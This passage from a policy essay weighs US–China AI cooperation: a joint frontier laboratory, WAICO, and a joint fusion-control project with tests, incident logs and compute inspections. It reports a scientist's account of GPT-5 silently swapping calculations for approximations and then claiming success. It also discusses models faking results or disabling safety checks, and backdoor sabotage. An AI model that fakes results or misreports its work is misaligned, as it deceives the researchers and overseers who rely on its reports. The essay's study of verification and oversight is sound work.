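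Pooling the best researchers, chips and trade secrets could also produce dangerous capabilities sooner. Brundage expects progress to speed up once his coalition reaches that stage. Companies often seem surprised by each other's new results, which suggests that each knows things the others don't. He accepts the risk because a project far ahead of everyone else could stop to deal with safety problems, and a smaller competitor could not catch up by taking fewer precautions. Forethought proposes going further by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. It would accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for more control over when to stop.

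This defence depends on a large lead. If China stayed close behind a Western project, the members would have sped up AI without gaining the time that was supposed to justify it. Ho and colleagues' safety project largely avoids this problem because it would not build frontier models, though safety research can sometimes make models more capable.

Other critics want a treaty and an inspection body before a joint laboratory. They argue that AI is dangerous mainly because governments lack the will to enforce rules, and that more research won't change this. They think a new public laboratory that trailed the companies would have little effect on the companies' behavior. Merging all the leading companies and pausing their work might help, but these critics don't expect that to happen. They would start with a treaty that sets red lines, then create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency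 (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

The IAEA's own history does not follow that order. Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, largely to spread the benefits of nuclear energy. It began work in 1957 with both superpowers as members, 11 years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Many countries accepted inspections in return for nuclear technology, so the offer of shared benefits did help bring about cooperation on risk, though through bargaining more than trust. But the inspections applied mainly to countries without nuclear weapons and did not cover the superpowers' arsenals. Sharing the technology also spread the danger. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

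Supporters of a laboratory can also reply that inspectors need tools, which a laboratory could develop. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult". Brundage's first step includes research on chips that report their location and have unforgeable identities, which would help inspectors whether or not anyone later built a joint model. A laboratory that developed only such tools would have more in common with the seismic stations in Kazakhstan than with CERN. For the United States and China, such a laboratory is the most promising of these ideas, because neither country would have to give the other a frontier model before it could check what the other was doing.

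### Where the proposals stand in 2026

None of these laboratories exists. Brundage himself says that the idea has a low "policy readiness level" and that its supporters have not yet worked out a detailed plan. Its most prominent supporter in the industry is Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He has called for both a CERN for AGI, to coordinate safety research, and a separate body like the IAEA. In July 2026 he called for an AI standards body, a less ambitious proposal than either (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*).

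That September, Elon Musk suggested that the top American and Chinese companies could evaluate each other's models before release (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*). Brundage's coalition would do the same in its second stage, but companies could try it without a joint laboratory. The measures Trump and Xi announced later that month did not include such evaluations.

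The label has acquired yet another meaning. In September, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) called on scientists to develop an institutional response. Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician, was concerned with how AI is changing science rather than with relations between rival states.

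China has turned its own proposal into an organisation, though not a laboratory. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards and the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. Iran and Vietnam were among five countries that signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

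WAICO's aims include safe AI as well as wider access to the technology. RCC, a body for communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these functions would let one country inspect another's models. Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its members come mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and do not include the United States. WAICO gives China a way to win influence in countries that cannot build the technology themselves, as Intelsat did for the United States in 1964, when the Soviet Union stayed outside.

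## What a joint AI-for-science project would share and reveal

In a joint AI-for-science project, the United States and China would use AI to solve research problems in fields such as fusion or medicine. They could build one model for one scientific task without sharing their frontier models, whereas a joint frontier laboratory would require them to pool the technology they most want to keep from each other. The science project would be easier to agree on, but each country might learn little from it about how the other handles dangerous AI.

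### Two national programmes

China started first on "AI for science". Goodrich (2026), in *Inside China's "AI for Science" Strategy*, writes that E Weinan, a Chinese mathematician who taught at Princeton for 25 years, coined the term in 2018. A dedicated institute opened in Beijing in 2021, and in 2023 the science ministry and the national science foundation launched a national initiative. A centre in Hefei works on AI control of fusion reactors and on "digital twins", detailed computer copies of a machine. At a state institute in Chengdu, AI-enhanced simulations reportedly cut preparation for each plasma shot from several days to half an hour. A 2024 plan for materials science provides for a national data centre to pool publications, datasets and AI models.

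The American programme is the Genesis Mission, which Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes "a race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to train scientific models on the government's data and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. A year later, the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) reported 297 research projects at 369 institutions and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from the mission's partners.

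Both governments want AI to speed up fusion, but neither designed its programme to include a rival. The American order requires strict vetting of outside users and compliance with export controls, although it also directs officials to look for international collaboration "to the extent appropriate". So far, the partners have been allies. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) names Japan as the first foreign partner. Each country plans to spend $500 million over five years, and eleven joint teams will use both countries' supercomputers for fusion and other fields. S&P Global reports that a fusion memorandum with Britain would allow the two countries to share key technical data.

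China could not join the Genesis Mission on the same terms. The Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) shows that the mission also involves the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, so a project with China would need its own computers and datasets.

American and Chinese researchers work together far more than their governments do. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that they collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, including on AI safety. The governments' renewed science agreement excludes AI, and their main shared project in a field that both programmes cover is ITER.

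### Choosing a field

A suitable field would offer both countries something they want, without helping either to build weapons. It should also involve frontier AI, so that the project is relevant to AI safety. These requirements conflict. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Field | Benefit to both | Danger in sharing | Need for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Earlier warnings of storms and floods | Low, since both already have good forecasts | Low |
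| Fusion control | Progress towards a new energy source | Low for magnetic machines, high for laser fusion | Low for the controller, higher for writing and checking its code |
| Materials | Better batteries and alloys | Medium, because aircraft and missiles use them too | Medium |
| Medicine | New drugs | Medium, from toxic compounds and patients' data | Medium |
| Biology | New vaccines and enzymes | High, because similar methods could help design a pathogen | Medium to high |

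Weather forecasting is the safest choice, but a joint project would add little because rivals already use the same key data. In 2023 Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Huawei each published an AI forecasting model trained on the same European archive of past weather. Both models were far smaller than a frontier language model.

Materials science has more immediate commercial value, which makes it harder to share. Goodrich expects AI to help China's military and space programmes through new materials, and to reduce the country's need for imports. In medicine, both governments restrict the export of patients' data. The models themselves can also be dangerous. In 2022 an American drug-design company reported that it had changed a model that normally avoided toxic molecules so that it searched for them instead. In under six hours, the model generated about 40,000, including the nerve agent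 VX.

Fusion is the best compromise. Governments opened up research on magnetic fusion machines in 1958, and a program that steers plasma in a reactor has no obvious use as a weapon. That program can be small, but researchers increasingly use general AI models to write simulations and analyse results. Those models can fail in ways that matter for safety. Goodrich quotes Brian Spears, a fusion scientist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who tried GPT-5 in his research. Spears found it useful, but said it replaced detailed calculations with approximations that showed the trends he wanted, without telling him, and then reported success. Safety researchers worry about the same behaviour in more dangerous settings.

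### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways that working with a rival on technical AI safety could harm a country. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It might help the rival catch up. It might expose other secrets, for example if a study of AI-driven cyberattacks requires detailed knowledge of the country's networks. It might also let the rival commit sabotage, for example by hiding a backdoor (a concealed way in) in software that both sides use.

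Bucknall and colleagues apply these risks to four areas of work. They rate verification research among the easier ones, because a verification method can be limited to confirming a claim one side has already made, such as how much computing a training run used. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of limited resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its hardware and security systems, and a rival that helped design the method could leave itself a way to fake compliance. The paper suggests developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

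Shared protocols, meaning written procedures and standards, also carry little risk, because they mostly record what both sides already know. They include a common definition of an AI incident and rules about what to report to whom. The main danger is that governments use standards to favour their own companies.

Joint evaluations are harder because testers checking whether a model can do something dangerous try to draw out its best performance, and the same techniques can make the model more useful. Telling language models to "think step by step", for instance, greatly improved their results on many tasks. A precise test for a dangerous ability also gives a developer a target to train toward. Shared infrastructure is difficult too, because a computer cluster built for safety research can also train harmful systems.

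These ratings cover the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, and they are based on argument rather than measurement. A protocol may be safe to share because it requires very little of anyone. The paper also rates research on verification, and such research is much easier to agree on than letting a rival's inspectors into a working data centre.

The same four risks look different in a scientific project. A plasma controller would do little to advance frontier AI, and any advantage one country gained from it would be mainly in energy technology. The data might reveal commercially sensitive weaknesses in a reactor's design. Sabotage is the most serious risk, because one country could tamper with the controller and damage the other's machine.

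### Ideas, chips and what a leak is worth

Ideas are harder to stop at a border than chips, because a researcher can carry them without any equipment. How much this matters depends on how much AI progress comes from ideas. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. He added that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Although Anthropic published this rough figure for computing, it did not say which new algorithms each model used or how much each one contributed, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

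Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a sense of what such secrets are worth. It estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If that rate holds, *t* years' worth of leaked ideas would be worth as much as multiplying a rival's computing power by 6^*t*. Six months of ideas would multiply it by about 2.4. A country with a tenth of its rival's computing power could make up the difference with

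log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

of the rival's ideas, or about 15 months.

That calculation probably overstates the danger, because many ideas work well only on a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. A rival with few chips would gain less from stealing it. Developers also need computers to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

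(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45.

With the same researchers and a tenth of the computing, progress would be about 35% as fast. But leaked ideas let the recipient skip many experiments, because someone else has already found out what works. Ideas leak more easily than hardware, but a country still needs hardware to make full use of them. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

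Inspections can leak ideas too. METR, an American research group, says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to see the evidence, but an inspector from China would probably see much less.

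Better algorithms also make it harder to regulate AI by counting operations. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some highly capable models, and said Anthropic wanted it lowered to 10²⁵. That would bring smaller clusters under the rules, so inspectors would have more sites to check.

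A fusion project could limit leaks by using published AI methods and hiring from fusion institutes instead of frontier AI companies. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, is useful for controlling plasma, but it has also produced many recent gains in language models. An expert from a frontier company might therefore reveal something valuable just by explaining how to make the training more efficient.

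### A joint model for controlling fusion plasma

The plasma in a tokamak constantly tends to move or change shape. Sensors measure the magnetic field around it, and a controller uses the readings to adjust the voltages on the magnet coils thousands of times a second. If control fails, the plasma can collapse within milliseconds and damage the machine, an event called a disruption. In 2022 Google DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory reported training a neural network in a simulator by reinforcement learning and then using it to control all 19 coils of a real tokamak.

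Suppose the United States and China decided to build a model that could do this on many tokamaks and also predict disruptions early enough to avoid them. They would need data from different machines, because a model trained on only one machine often works badly on another. EAST in Hefei and DIII-D in San Diego are obvious candidates. Their engineers have worked together before, and when EAST started operating in 2006, it used control software adapted from DIII-D's.

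| | From China | From the United States | What each learns about the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Very long plasma shots from EAST | Short shots in many plasma shapes from DIII-D | How reliably its machine runs and how often it fails |
| Computing | Half the cost of a cluster of 1,000 chips | The other half | How efficiently its engineers use chips |
| Code | Digital twins from Hefei | Control software and disruption predictors | How carefully it writes and checks software |
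| People | Plasma physicists and control engineers | Plasma physicists and control engineers | Who is competent, and who can stop an experiment |

American export controls would make it hard to put the best chips in China, so the partners would probably place the cluster in a third country. They would convert their records to a common format, train the model together and publish it. Publication would remove the temptation to copy the model and leave the project, a temptation that is a serious weakness of the proposed frontier laboratories.

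In this form, the project would produce useful science. Each side would also learn how competent the other's engineers were, which matters in any later safety agreement. But the project would reveal almost nothing about whether either government could be trusted with dangerous AI, since a government that planned to break a safety agreement would also want better fusion control.

### Adding tests, a log and inspections

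The easiest addition is to agree on tests that each new version of the controller must pass before use. The partners could first test it in a simulator, then run it alongside the existing controller on real shots, where it would receive the same readings but not control the magnets. Finally, it would control low-power shots, with the existing controller ready to take over. The partners would set the pass marks in advance, and each would write some test cases that the other had not seen.

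These tests would mainly protect the tokamaks. They would also show whether a partner accepts a failed test when that means losing weeks of experiments, but the stakes would be too low for this to predict how the partner would behave in an arms race.

Tests of the AI models that write the project's code would be more informative. Each country could use its own frontier model without giving the other access to the model's internals. The partners could agree on 200 fusion problems, some impossible to solve as stated, and record how often each model admitted failure and how often it faked a result. This would avoid most of the problems that Bucknall and colleagues see in joint evaluations, because the questions would not involve weapons or cyberattacks. A good score would prove little, since a government could enter a specially prepared version of its model. The government's response to a bad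 score would reveal more, especially if it shared the cause and the remedy.

A shared incident log would cover failures after the tests. Each entry could state what happened, which software version was involved, who noticed and what changed afterwards, and could be due within perhaps three days. The partners could check many entries against the raw sensor data. If the controller normally failed in 1% of shots, the chance of no failures in 300 shots would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an empty log after that many shots would look suspicious.

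Failures of the coding models would be easier to hide, since they leave no trace in the plasma data. A laboratory that reported its own country's leading model for falsifying a simulation or switching off a safety check would be sending a costly signal in Kydd's sense. Officials could also copy the log's definition of an incident for the two governments' new channel, which still lacks one. This would be a clear case of carry-over.

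Independent evaluators could help keep the log accurate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place outside evaluators in the company to verify safety practices and report incidents. A fusion project could bring in specialists from countries that both partners accept to do the same work.

Inspecting the project's computers is the most demanding addition. The cluster would regularly save copies of the model during training, along with a record of the data used between one copy and the next. Inspectors would pick some of these segments at random, rerun them on their own equipment and check that the results matched. If a fraction *f* of the recorded work was false and they reran *n* segments, their chance of catching at least one false segment would be

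1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With 5% of the record false, 60 reruns would give them a 95% chance.

The inspections could show that nobody was secretly using the cluster to train a frontier model. Such training would be possible but slow. If each of the 1,000 chips performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a good engineer gets from an Nvidia H100, the cluster would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. A government that wanted to train a dangerous model would instead use one of its own data centres, which the fusion inspectors would never enter.

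Inspecting the cluster would therefore provide a working method rather than evidence about a rival's conduct. Bucknall and colleagues similarly suggest that a shared research cluster could demonstrate techniques for verifying computation. The partners could make the exercise more realistic by treating the fusion model as secret and requiring inspectors to confirm the record without seeing the model. American and Russian weapons laboratories addressed a similar problem with their information barrier for warheads.

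The evidence would be much stronger if each country then let inspectors use the method in one large data centre it used for frontier AI, because a cheating country would have more to lose by agreeing. The inspectors would still learn only about that data centre.

### Would the partners still join?

Governments and companies might refuse to join a fusion project that came with AI inspectors. Past experience supports this worry. At the US-China Clean Energy Research Center, American participants rarely shared technology they already owned. CERN attracted members partly by avoiding anything governments wanted to keep secret.

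Some of the additions would not put partners off. No laboratory would let an untested controller run an expensive tokamak, so engineers would want the tests anyway. They would probably accept a log of plasma failures for the same reason. Companies would be more reluctant to report failures of their AI models, because the reports could embarrass them or lead to lawsuits. Inspectors at the joint cluster would see only work that the partners had already agreed to share. Inspections of other data centres would meet the most resistance, and a project that required them from the start would probably never begin.

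Partners would most readily accept the parts that reveal least about their intentions. A staged agreement could help, with tests and a log in the first year, inspections of the cluster in the second, and a trial at one outside data centre later. But the partners would have to write the later stages into the original agreement and tie funding to them. In the space station programme, Congress had to relax its conditions on payments to Russia once NASA depended on Soyuz. The fusion partners should keep their national programmes running so that either can still leave.

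A government's refusal to allow the inspections would be hard to interpret, because even an honest government has secrets to protect. A public refusal could still damage trust, so it would be sensible for unofficial experts to discuss the inspections privately before either government proposed them.

If insisting on the safety parts prevented useful fusion research, that would be a real loss, but probably a modest one, since both countries have large fusion programmes and already belong to ITER. Leaving out the AI inspections makes sense if the main goal is fusion power. It makes less sense if the main goal is AI safety, because neither government would learn much from the fusion model alone about what the other was doing in its frontier data centres.
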